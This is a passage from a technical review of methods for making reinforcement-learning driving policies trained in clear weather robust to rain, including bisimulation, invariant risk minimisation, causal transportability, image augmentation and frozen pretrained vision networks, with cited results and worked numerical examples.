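Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use this distance to train an image encoder. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), takes pairs of past observations, encodes them as $z_i$ and $z_j$, and minimises

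$$J(\phi)=\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-\lvert r_i-r_j\rvert-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

$\hat P$ is a learned model of the next encoding, and $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula when the predictions are Gaussian. The encoder does not have to reproduce the image, so it can leave out clouds and building façades. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that an encoding with the exact bisimulation distances contains the causal ancestors of the reward and is insensitive to everything else. They give the shift from day to night as an example of an intervention that changes the images but not the dynamics or the reward.

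They also tested DBC in CARLA, on a figure-eight highway with 20 other vehicles. The policy had five roof cameras and 1,000 time steps, or 50 seconds, to drive as far as it could. The reward was progress along the road minus penalties for collisions and steering. DeepMDP, one of the comparison methods, also learns a compact model of the environment. After 100,000 training steps, 100 drives gave these results:

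| Measure | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives that reached 100 metres | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Average distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues write that DBC learned invariance to clouds, weather and time of day, but they describe no test in weather withheld from training. DBC learned this task faster than SAC with visual distractions present, which does not establish that its policy would transfer to rain.

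Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, found that DBC's distance estimate is biased. A state should be at distance zero from itself, but DBC samples the two actions in each pair independently. When it compares a state with itself, the actions usually differ, so their rewards can differ too, which makes the training target positive. The researchers remove this bias by using the same random numbers for both actions and both predicted next states.

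Bisimulation also does not solve the shadow problem. The distance determines which facts the encoder should keep, such as the presence of an obstacle, but not which pixels it should use to detect them. At clear noon, a shadow indicates an obstacle more reliably than the obstacle's shape does, so an encoder trained only at noon could match the distances best by relying on shadows. The training pairs also come entirely from past experience, so if that experience contains no rain, the loss does not require the encoder to encode a rainy image of a lorry the same way as a dry one.

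### Does robust driving require a causal model?

The methods described so far use causal ideas to make a policy more robust. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, conversely, any agent that is robust to a wide enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The result does not depend on how the agent learned or what kind of network it uses.

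Their measure of robustness is regret, the difference between the expected utility of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy. The shifts are local interventions, which change the value of one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by making every road wet or moving every obstacle a metre to the right. The set $\Sigma$ contains all such interventions and all random mixtures of them. Let $\pi_\sigma$ be the agent's policy under shift $\sigma$ and $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best policy under the same shift. The condition is

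$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\Sigma$$

where $U$ is the utility and $\delta$ is the largest regret allowed. An observer who knows the utility function and the agent's policy under every shift can then reconstruct a causal model whose probabilities $P'$ are close to the true ones:

$$\lvert P'(v_i\mid\text{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid\text{pa}_i)\rvert\le\kappa(\delta)$$

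Here $v_i$ is the value of a variable and $\text{pa}_i$ are the values of its parents. The error bound $\kappa(\delta)$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. As regret increases, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a car receives no information about the road ahead and has to choose whether to brake. Needless braking costs 1 and hitting an obstacle costs 9, so braking is better when the probability of an obstacle is above 10%. Now mix the normal road with an intervention that always places an obstacle there. If a perfect agent switches to braking when the intervention has a 5.3% share of the mixture, the normal frequency $p$ of obstacles must satisfy

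$$p+0.053\,(1-p)=0.10$$

which gives $p\approx0.05$. The agent's decisions have revealed a fact about the world. With enough different mixtures, Richens and Everitt recover the whole graph and all its probabilities for every variable that influences the utility.

The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions only where probabilities are finely balanced. It assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise a fixed habit would be enough. It also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that copes with unknown shifts must have learned at least as much.

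The most restrictive assumption for driving is that the agent's decision does not change any part of the environment that affects its utility. Steering a car violates this assumption, unlike classifying an image, because it changes the car's position and often what other drivers do. The theorem therefore does not cover ordinary reinforcement learning, in which actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which, judging by its title, makes such an extension.

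Even with that extension, a good score on one shift would be weak evidence of a policy's causal knowledge. The shape rule from the obstacle example is right 85% of the time in overcast rain. No rule based on the two cues can do better there, so its regret is zero, even though it contains no information about sunlight, clouds or shadows. The rule falls short at noon, when using the shadow would be right 95% of the time. An agent with low regret in every weather would have to use shadows in sunshine and ignore them in rain, which requires knowing how the light affects each cue. The theorem is about this more capable agent, while IRM is designed to find the simpler shape rule. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of shifts to require some causal knowledge, but less than a full model.

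A policy with an accurate causal model could still score badly in rain. Richens and Everitt show that such a model is enough to find a good policy after a shift, but only if the agent knows what has shifted. A car could model braking on wet roads accurately and still brake too late because it has not detected that the road is wet.

The theorem also does not show how to train such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it cannot learn one if its training data fit several models equally well. In the obstacle example, data collected only at noon in clear weather fit both a world where the shadow cue is always 95% reliable and one where it fails as soon as clouds arrive.

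## When does invariance fail to help?

Training for invariance does not help when the clear-weather data fail to reveal which cues will become unreliable in rain, or when the right action is different in rain. In heavy rain, the camera may also stop recording information the policy needs, which a better representation of the image cannot recover.

### How many kinds of clear weather are enough?

Clear-weather data can supply more training environments than noon and evening, such as summer and winter or motorway and village, but many cues change along with them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs in a simple model. The answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ (say, obstacle or clear road), and the image depends on two groups of features:

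$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same relation to the answer in every environment. The environmental features $z_e$, such as shadows and glare, also correlate with the answer, but their mean $\mu_e$ and spread $\sigma_e$ differ between environments. Let $d_e$ be the number of environmental features and $E$ the number of training environments. If the image is a linear function of the features, IRM finds the best invariant rule when $E>d_e$, apart from degenerate cases. When $E \le d_e$, the rule that minimises IRM's objective generally relies on environmental features and has a lower training error than the invariant rule. More images from the same environments would not help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited supply.

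A small example shows how invariance can fail to remove a false cue. Suppose a shadow signal and a brightness signal each have a variance of 1. The table gives their average values when there is an obstacle, and the signs reverse when there is none.

| Environment | Shadow | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Clear evening (training) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Overcast rain (test) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

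Each signal is unstable on its own, but their sum has the same relation to obstacles at noon and in the evening, so it appears invariant. In rain, the sum becomes evidence against an obstacle. A third clear environment, such as a hazy morning when both signals average 1, would give a sum of 2 and show that the sum is not invariant. Two environments were enough in the earlier example of the shape and the shadow because it had only one misleading cue.

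The number of environments required grows quickly. With 50 features, 10 of them invariant, Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition requires 41 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues called their own figure of 45 pessimistic, but in this model it is close to the true number.

Camera images are not linear functions of shadows and lanes, and for non-linear functions the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a rule that nearly satisfies IRM's penalised objective and matches the invariant rule on almost all the training data, but behaves like a rule from ordinary training in environments far from the training ones. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, such a rule can differ from the invariant one on fewer than four training images in a million. If there are two training environments and the test environment's mean is about 34 units from theirs, the rule uses the false cues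 in about 98% of test images. By comparison, a typical image is about 10 units from its own environment's mean.

Training environments that roughly cover the range of test environments can prevent this, but ordinary training would then do well too. The guarantee is therefore missing where invariance would be useful, such as when a policy must drive in monsoon rain without having trained in it. However, the proof shows only that the bad rule exists, not that a network trained by gradient descent would find it.

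*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves that with two yes-or-no cues, as in the shape and shadow example, exact IRM needs only two different environments to identify the invariant rules. The practical version, IRMv1, can still fail. In one of the paper's examples, the stable cue is right 90% of the time, while the unstable cue is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When the unstable cue is right only 10% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for IRMv1 with a very large penalty. Adding environments does not change this result if the unstable cue is right more than 72% of the time in each of them.

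All three rules still follow the stable cue when the cues disagree, so the error is in their confidence. If the stable cue indicates an obstacle and the unstable one does not, the output corresponds to a 90% probability of an obstacle under exact IRM and 65% under the practical version, so a car that brakes above 50% would brake in both cases. In experiments with neural networks, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training on this problem and clearly better on the original Coloured MNIST.

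Exact invariance is also fragile when data are finite. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, shifting the cues' error rates by half a percentage point or less made the strict linear version return the rule that always outputs zero.

Whether two environments are enough depends on how conditions change between them. For a finite set of possible images, Kamath and colleagues proved that two are almost always enough if the probabilities vary analytically, which roughly means that their values over any short range determine their values everywhere. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many environments from one part of the range may not be enough. The change from noon to evening might be regular enough for the first result to apply. Rain on a windscreen looks more like the second case, because clear-weather images contain nothing like drops, wipers and running water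 to extrapolate from.

### What later theory changed

Other methods can need far fewer environments than IRM. The algorithm in *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) divides the training environments into groups and uses a new group in each round. It keeps only the combinations of features whose averages and correlations, among examples with the same correct answer, match across the group's environments. A false combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so each round removes more of the environmental features.

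Under a stronger assumption, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of environmental features. Going from 100 such features to 10,000 roughly doubles the number of environments needed, while the number IRM needs grows a hundredfold. The assumption is that, for a given label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. A pedestrian's outline may satisfy this at noon and in the evening, but is unlikely to when seen through running water.

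In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) make no assumptions about how environments resemble one another. They assume only that some rule does reasonably well in all of them, and they measure how many environments a learner needs to find such a rule. That number depends on how varied the candidate rules and the environments are, and it can be very small when the environments are alike. But the learner has to draw its training environments at random from the same population as the test environments, so the result doesn't apply to a policy trained only on clear days and tested in a year that includes a monsoon.

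### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training on pooled data (empirical risk minimisation) with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, none about driving. Every method had the same networks, the same image alterations and 20 random choices of settings. The whole study was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. Each test used one kind of image (a domain) that had been left out of training.

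Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the unseen domains, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that large networks, strong image alterations and careful tuning explain why ordinary training did so much better than in earlier papers. The way they chose each method's settings also mattered:

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured MNIST: ordinary | Coloured MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ordinary | All seven datasets: IRM |
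|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

Even on Coloured MNIST, which its inventors designed to demonstrate it, IRM had a clear advantage only when its settings were chosen using data from the test domain. For a clear-weather policy, that would mean tuning on monsoon images. IRM's penalty weight $\lambda$ is especially hard to set without such images, because a value that works well in clear weather may be useless in rain.

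Newer methods have done slightly better. On PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for the later method SAGM. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of about 2 to 4 points for a new causal method on three datasets, with the main image network frozen. In a test on the PACS photos with the whole network trained, the new method scored 95.0%, against 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM. Photos are an easy test for a network already trained on photos, so this tie is weak evidence against the method.

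*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a comparison on other kinds of data. It covers 7,402 networks trained on combinations such as video with sound, and describes the gains over ordinary training as marginal. That description fits the results for judging a speaker's sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% against 65.6% for ordinary training, but it understates those for diagnosing motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% against 69.9%. No method was best on every task, and one that came first on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults.

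Invariance methods may tie with ordinary training partly because of how they are tested. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the success of ordinary training to datasets in which false cues do not change in a harmful way, so relying on them does little harm. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* finds groups of test images in which such cues do harm, even though the average over all images looks fine. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that large models may already have seen much of the test material during pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends training from scratch, or pretraining without labels, and testing on several domains.

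Monsoon rain could well be one of the harmful changes, since asphalt darkens when wet, which may reverse the brightness cue. IRM might then help a driving policy more than its average over seven image datasets suggests. Someone would still have to show this on a driving policy, with settings chosen only in clear weather.

### The mailbox in every scene

Suppose drivers in the training data slow down near mailboxes at noon, in the evening and at night, perhaps because mailboxes tend to be near houses. Comparing those environments then cannot reveal that the mailbox is a false cue.

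Guo and colleagues built this problem into a test of auditing methods. They generated 400 simple scenes in sunny, rainy and night conditions, and wrote a mock planner with two deliberate faults. It braked for mailboxes in all conditions and for roadside billboards only in sunshine. It also varied sensibly with the conditions, taking extra care around pedestrians at night and around cars cutting in during rain. An auditing method had to flag the objects that influenced the plan but should not have.

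Their invariance test flagged influential kinds of object whose effect on the plan varied between conditions. It caught billboards, but missed the mailboxes and wrongly flagged pedestrians and cars cutting in. The alternative, CADET, uses physics. It removes one detected object at a time and measures how far the plan moves. It also computes a plausibility score $\rho$ from the object's position, speed and class and the detector's confidence. The score is high for an object that is in the car's path or will soon collide with it, and near zero for a mailbox on the verge. In this test, the suspicion score for an object amounts to

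$$\text{suspicion}=\text{influence}\times(1-\rho)$$

with a rule that protects any object whose $\rho$ is at least 0.6. The full score has another term for influence that varies between conditions, but it had no effect here.

| Basis for flagging an object | Flags that were right | Faults found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong influence on the plan | 34% | 92% | 0.50 |
| Physically irrelevant | 19% | 91% | 0.31 |
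| Influence varies between conditions | 11% | 20% | 0.14 |
| CADET (influence and physics) | 95% | 89% | 0.92 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score, with 1 as the best value. Wrong flags made the planner much worse at responding to real hazards. With no objects hidden, it responded correctly to a change in a real hazard, such as a car ahead braking, in 69% of cases. Hiding the objects that the invariance test flagged reduced this to 16%, whereas hiding the objects that CADET flagged left it at 69%.

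The benchmark favours CADET because both planted faults are objects beside the road, which CADET's physics score detects. A shadow or a dark patch of asphalt has no speed or class, so CADET would have nothing to score. Its plausibility score also comes from the planner's own detections, so the audit cannot protect a pedestrian whom rain hides from the detector.

Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a real planner trained by imitation, on 81 recorded frames from nuScenes. On average, physically relevant road users influenced its plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. But the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame moved the plan about as much as an average relevant one. Hiding the suspicious objects raised the plan's average distance from the human driver's path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues argue that this distance cannot be used to detect a change in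 what the planner relies on. They may be right, but without a closed-loop test it is unknown whether hiding the objects made the driving safer.

### Rain as a reason to drive differently

The mock planner was right to be more cautious about cars cutting in during rain, but the invariance test counted this as a fault. It would also fault a policy for slowing down because wet roads have less grip. Suppose a lorry has stopped 30 metres ahead and the policy takes half a second to react. With the friction values used earlier, the car can stop in time from 62 km/h on dry asphalt but only from 49 km/h on wet. A policy that ignores the weather has to use one speed for both. At 62 km/h it would hit the lorry at about 40 km/h in the wet, while 49 km/h would be safe in both conditions but needlessly slow on most days of the year.

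A policy should recognise pedestrians and lanes the same way in any weather, and the laws of motion it uses to relate speed, friction and stopping distance should also stay the same. Its speed, following distance and the moment it starts braking should change with the weather. Invariance should therefore be required of parts of the policy but not of its final output.

A policy can do this by taking an estimate of friction, $\hat\mu$, as an extra input, giving $\pi(a\mid o,\hat\mu)$. During reinforcement learning, engineers can draw a new friction value for each simulated drive and give it to the policy. A second network learns to estimate that value from recent commands and the car's response to them, and it supplies the estimate on the road, where the true value is unknown. The training images can all be sunny, but a policy that has practised on slippery roads is no longer strictly a clear-weather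 policy.

Errors in the estimate have unequal costs. The table continues the example of the stopped lorry, with a true friction coefficient of 0.4 and a policy that drives as fast as its estimate allows:

| Estimated friction | Speed chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43 km/h | stops with 6 m to spare |
| 0.4 | 49 km/h | stops just in time |
| 0.5 | 54 km/h | hits the lorry at 24 km/h |
| 0.7 (dry value) | 62 km/h | hits the lorry at 40 km/h |

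Underestimating the friction coefficient $\mu$ by 0.1 slows the car by 6 km/h, while overestimating it by 0.1 causes a crash. The policy should therefore act on the low end of the plausible range, which requires knowing how uncertain the estimate is. The estimate will often be uncertain because gentle driving reveals little about grip. Braking at 0.2 $g$ without skidding shows only that $\mu$ is at least 0.2, which fits both wet and dry asphalt. Small differences in wheel slip, a camera or a rain sensor can give an earlier hint, but the policy still has to learn in the wet how a road's wet appearance relates to its friction.

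Direct evidence from driving is lacking here, but a related experiment suggests we should not expect too much from causal models of physics. In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) trained reinforcement-learning controllers to balance a pole on a cart and to swing up a pendulum, then tested them with a longer, heavier pole or pendulum. On the cart, the accuracy of the learned causal graph had no clear relation to the full system's improvement over its base controller (a correlation of −0.15 over ten training runs). On the pendulum, a reliability check switched the causal planner off in every run, and forcing it to act in development runs made the result worse. The test was mild, since none of the ten methods compared lost more than 8% of its return on the cart. The safeguards also kept the causal planner from ever changing the controller's preferred action. The experiment therefore leaves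 open how much a good friction model could help on a wet road.

### Which parts of clear-weather knowledge carry over

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory of transportability to work out when a causal result from one setting holds in another. They start with a causal graph and mark every variable whose mechanism differs between the two settings. For a move from clear weather to monsoon rain, the marked variables are the camera image, the friction and the behaviour of other drivers. Stopping distance is unmarked because it depends on speed and friction in the same way in both settings, so knowledge of that relationship can carry over unchanged.

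Sometimes a result carries over after a correction. Let $a$ be a certain late braking manoeuvre, and suppose for the moment that the weather affects the risk of a crash only through friction. Then

$$P^*(\text{crash}\mid do(a))=\sum_\mu P(\text{crash}\mid do(a),\mu)\,P^*(\mu)$$

where the star stands for the monsoon and $do(a)$ means that the car carries out the manoeuvre whatever the circumstances. The first factor on the right can come from tests elsewhere, and only the mix of friction values $P^*(\mu)$ has to come from monsoon roads. For illustration, take crash risks of 1% on dry asphalt, 20% on wet asphalt and 90% near aquaplaning. If 10% of monsoon driving is on dry asphalt, 80% on wet and 10% near aquaplaning, the overall risk is $0.1+16+9\approx25\%$, compared with 1% when every road is dry.

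A clear-weather dataset contains the 1% risk in the formula but neither of the other two, and reweighting dry drives cannot produce them. An engineer could measure them on a watered test track in clear weather. If spray also delays the braking, or other drivers brake more abruptly, the formula needs terms for those variables.

Transportability requires less than IRM because it allows the rule to change as long as each part is either stable or measured again. But it depends on having the right graph, and clear-weather data alone may not reveal a missing arrow.

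### What the sensors did not record

Like the block assumption, Rosenfeld and colleagues' model requires the image to contain all the features, which running water on a lens can prevent. If $s$ is the road situation, $o$ the image and $\phi(o)$ any representation of the image, then

$$I(s;\phi(o))\le I(s;o)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Processing can discard information about the road but cannot add any that the image lacks.

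Consider a crossing where one approach in five meets a pedestrian. In clear weather the camera shows every pedestrian, so an empty-looking crossing is empty. Now suppose rain hides half the pedestrians so completely that the image is the same as for an empty crossing in that rain. The probability that someone is there, given an empty-looking image, is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8}\approx11\%$$

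Rain can hide a pedestrian from the camera, and no network can tell for certain from that one image whether someone is there. If hitting someone is nine times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 10%. It may therefore need to brake at a crossing that looks empty in the rain, but not at one that looks empty in the sun. A policy can't make this distinction if its representation hides the weather, because the weather is the only sign that the view is unreliable.

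More observations can provide information that further processing of one image cannot recover. If rain hid the pedestrian independently in each of three images, the probability that a pedestrian was there would fall to 3% after all three looked empty. The real gain would be smaller because water on the glass often covers the same spot for several frames. Radar is a better second source because it fails for different reasons, and it degraded least in the German rain hall. But adding inputs doesn't guarantee better results. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, three kinds of input did not consistently beat the best pair, and every method got significantly worse when an input was corrupted or missing.

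Training in clear weather can also favour a cue that rain will hide. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two cues, each of which has a stable relation to the answer but is sometimes blank. An invariant rule can use only one of them. The first could be radar, which is blank a third of the time in any weather, and the second a camera, which is blank 13% of the time in training. IRM selects the camera because its training loss is lower, at 0.461 against 0.470 for the radar. If rain makes the camera blank 93% of the time, its loss rises to 0.497, barely better than the 0.5 of a rule that always outputs zero, while the radar's loss stays at 0.470.

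## Which training methods reduce the loss, and by how much?

The largest measured improvement comes from planners that use a large pretrained vision network without training it further. They lost about 1% of their score when the appearance of the scene changed, while the original versions lost 6% to 10%. But none of these planners were trained by reinforcement learning. Training on altered images has helped reinforcement-learning policies, though less reliably, and there is even less evidence on methods for slippery roads.

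### Training on altered images

Image augmentation means training a policy on altered copies of its camera images. DrQ, the mildest version, shifts each image by a few pixels. SVEA uses stronger changes, such as random convolution, which scrambles colours and textures by passing the image through a filter with random weights, and random overlay, which blends the image with an unrelated picture.

This method alters images in ways that don't resemble rain. It relies on the assumptions that the correct action stays the same in the altered image and that a policy able to ignore many irrelevant changes will also ignore those caused by rain.

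The earlier two-feature example shows how altering the training images can help. There, $k_1$ weighted the lane line and $k_2$ the brightness cue, and every policy with $k_1+3k_2=1$ drove perfectly in clear weather. If some altered images make the road darker than the verge, the brightness signal reverses, and the policy must also satisfy $k_1-3k_2=1$. Only $k_1=1$ and $k_2=0$ meet both conditions, so the policy learns to ignore brightness without seeing any rain. DrQ shifts images by a few pixels, which moves the lane line and the edge of the road together and leaves the brightness cue as useful as before. This may be why it did so badly in simulated rain.

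Strong alterations can also destabilise reinforcement learning, because the policy learns partly from its own predictions. A value function $Q(o,a)$ predicts the return that will follow action $a$ when the camera shows image $o$. Training compares this prediction with a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value predicted from the next image. SVEA alters the current image but computes the target from the clean next image. Yuan, Ma and colleagues use a loss of the same form in TLDA:

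$$L_Q=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(o_t,a_t)-y_t)^2\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(\tilde o_t,a_t)-y_t)^2\big],\qquad y_t=r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})$$

$\tilde o_t$ is the altered copy, $y_t$ is the target, and $V$ is the predicted return from the next image. The first term trains the value function on clean images as usual. The second trains it to predict the same value for the altered copy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term.

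Suppose the predicted value of the next image is 50 when the image is clean, but varies between 30 and 70 when it is altered. With $\gamma=0.99$, using altered images to compute the target would shift it by up to about 20 in either direction, even though nothing on the road had changed. The error would carry over into later targets.

Even with clean targets, strong augmentation can lower performance in the training setting. When Yuan, Ma and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a brick, DrQ scored 136 in that setting and SVEA only 49. With a differently coloured platform, DrQ fell to 0.8 and SVEA to 24. TLDA did much better than SVEA in both settings, scoring 124 and 89. It finds the parts of an image that it can safely alter by blurring small patches in turn and measuring how much each blur changes the policy's action.

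TLDA could in principle preserve a policy's reliance on bad cues, because it avoids altering the parts of the image the policy already uses. If the policy steers by the brightness of the road, for example, TLDA may leave the road unaltered. In CARLA, TLDA still outperformed SVEA in wet and rainy weather, although its own performance also dropped sharply.

Success on simulated robots is a poor guide to success on a wet road. When Sun and colleagues played videos behind the robots, SVEA had an average return of 467 over five tasks, compared with 145 for plain SAC. On their CARLA highway, SVEA averaged 162 metres over the five wet or rainy weathers, slightly less than SAC's 177. This may be because a video background leaves the robot's appearance unchanged, while rain changes how the road looks. *RL-ViGen* reports a better result for SVEA, which kept far more of its return in rain at sunset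 than DrQ-v2 did.

### Rewarding attention to fewer pixels

A pixel's saliency is how strongly it influences a network's output. SGQN uses saliency to focus the value function on a small part of each clean image, and trains another network to keep the same focus in altered copies. Sun and colleagues' method, SCPL, also applies the focus directly to the altered copies.

SCPL calculates how much the predicted value would change if each pixel changed slightly. It keeps the most influential pixels and blacks out the rest, which gives a masked image $m(o)$. The loss for the value function is

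$$\begin{aligned}L_Q={}&\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(o,a)-y)^2+(Q(\tilde o,a)-y)^2\big]\\&+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(m(o),a)-Q(o,a))^2+(Q(m(\tilde o),a)-Q(\tilde o,a))^2\big]\end{aligned}$$

The top line has the same purpose as SVEA's loss. The bottom line penalises the value function if blacking out the less influential pixels changes its prediction, so the network has to base that prediction on a small part of the image.

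A second loss trains the encoder, which turns the image into a compact code $e$:

$$L_T=\mathbb{E}\big[(e'-P(e,a))^2+(r-R(e,a))^2\big]+\text{the same terms for the altered copy}$$

$P$ predicts the next code $e'$, and $R$ predicts the reward. $R$ can predict a collision penalty, for example, only if the code contains the position of the car ahead.

The policy has its own loss:

$$L_\pi=\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid e)-Q(e,a)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid e)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde e)\big)\big]$$

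The first part is SAC's usual loss, which favours actions with a high predicted value while $\alpha$ preserves some randomness. The second part penalises the policy for acting differently on the clean code $e$ and the altered code $\tilde e$, using the KL divergence to measure how much the two probability distributions over actions differ.

Sun and colleagues support this last term with a theorem that the loss of return is at most a constant times $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference between the action probabilities in training and test. As stated, this limit is too low when $\delta$ is small. Suppose a policy always takes an action worth 1, but altered images make it take one worth 0 with probability 0.001. With $\gamma=0.99$, its return falls by 0.1, while the theorem's limit is only 0.02. A correct limit is $2\varepsilon\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest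 advantage or disadvantage of any action. In this example it is 0.2. Acting consistently therefore does limit the loss, but less tightly than the theorem suggests.

Most of SCPL's gain on simulated robots came from its value-function loss. Adding this loss to SAC raised the average return with video backgrounds from 145 to 733. Adding the policy loss raised the return to 819, and adding the encoder loss raised it to 853. SVEA averaged 467, which suggests that SCPL's masking terms contribute a lot, although differences in tuning may explain some of the gap.

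The mask comes from the value function, so, like TLDA, it can keep a bad cue, which only the altered images can expose. The pixels SCPL attended to also matched the relevant parts of the scene only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.46 for both SVEA and SGQN.

On the CARLA highway, SCPL averaged 352 metres in wet or rainy weather, 69% more than SGQN. Part of this advantage comes from better driving in general. In hard rain at noon, SCPL lost almost as large a share of its clear-weather distance as SAC did, though it lost much less in rain at sunset.

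### Varying the weather in the simulator

Domain randomisation draws new conditions for each simulated drive and trains the policy to do well on average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[J_w(\pi)\big]$$

Engineers choose the distribution $q$ of the conditions $w$, which can include rainfall, puddles, fog and the height of the sun. The method assumes that $q$ includes conditions close to the real weather. A policy trained in simulated rain is no longer a clear-weather policy, but this may be a reasonable trade-off.

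Training in a few fixed weather conditions can leave out combinations of them. The CIRL driver, for example, trained in rain and at sunset, but never in rain at sunset. Choosing rainfall and sun height independently for each drive would fill this gap. If a quarter of drives have heavy rain and a quarter have a low sun, about one in sixteen will have both.

The vision part can also train on varied weather while the policy learns only in clear weather. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* describes such a method by Xing and colleagues, which first learns a representation that is consistent across several visual settings and then trains a policy on that representation in one of them. This requires images of rain, but the policy doesn't have to practice driving in it.

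In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy in bad weather from the start. Their source domain, where the policy is trained before transfer, is a town in the CARLA simulator at night with heavy rain and dense fog. Precipitation is set to 90% and the sun is 25 degrees below the horizon. The experiment therefore does not test transfer from clear weather to rain.

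The policy uses a graph of nearby vehicles, pedestrians, signals and lanes, and gives more weight to objects that are close and confidently detected. The reward favors safety, progress, comfort and well-observed situations. When uncertainty is high during training, the method makes the policy's actions less random. A transfer stage then aligns the policy's actions, attention and uncertainty between towns.

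The policy completed 91.2% of its drives in the source town and all of them in Town05 without further training. In Town02 it completed 85.0% with the full transfer method, compared with 72.1% for the weakest variant. These results concern new towns, but they suggest that a policy can learn to drive in simulated rain and darkness, so clear-weather policies may be able to recover some of their losses. The policies differ too much in their inputs and tasks to estimate how much.

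### Freezing a pretrained vision network

Training a policy's vision on driving data can teach it cues that are specific to clear weather. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, avoid this by using DINOv3, a network that learned general visual features from a very large collection of unlabelled images. They freeze its weights and train only a small adapter and the planner that uses its output. This approach assumes that DINOv3 already represents wet and dry streets similarly.

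The navdream benchmark uses 2,304 recorded scenes from NAVSIM. An image generator redrew the camera images in ten styles: heavy rain, heavy snow, dawn, dusk, light dust, dappled light, vintage photo, digital noise, motion blur and toy-like computer graphics. The rain prompt specified dense drops, splashes on slippery ground and slightly blurred distant views. The road layout, the traffic and the human driver's path stayed the same, so the benchmark measures almost only the effect of changing the images.

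Wang and colleagues compared three versions of each planner: the original, one also trained on five of the styles, and one with frozen DINOv3 features. They tested on the other five styles, using scenes that were not in the style training. The score is an average of progress, comfort and similar measures, multiplied by penalties for collisions, leaving the road and breaking traffic rules.

| Planner | Version | Original images | New styles | Loss |
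|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | original | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% |
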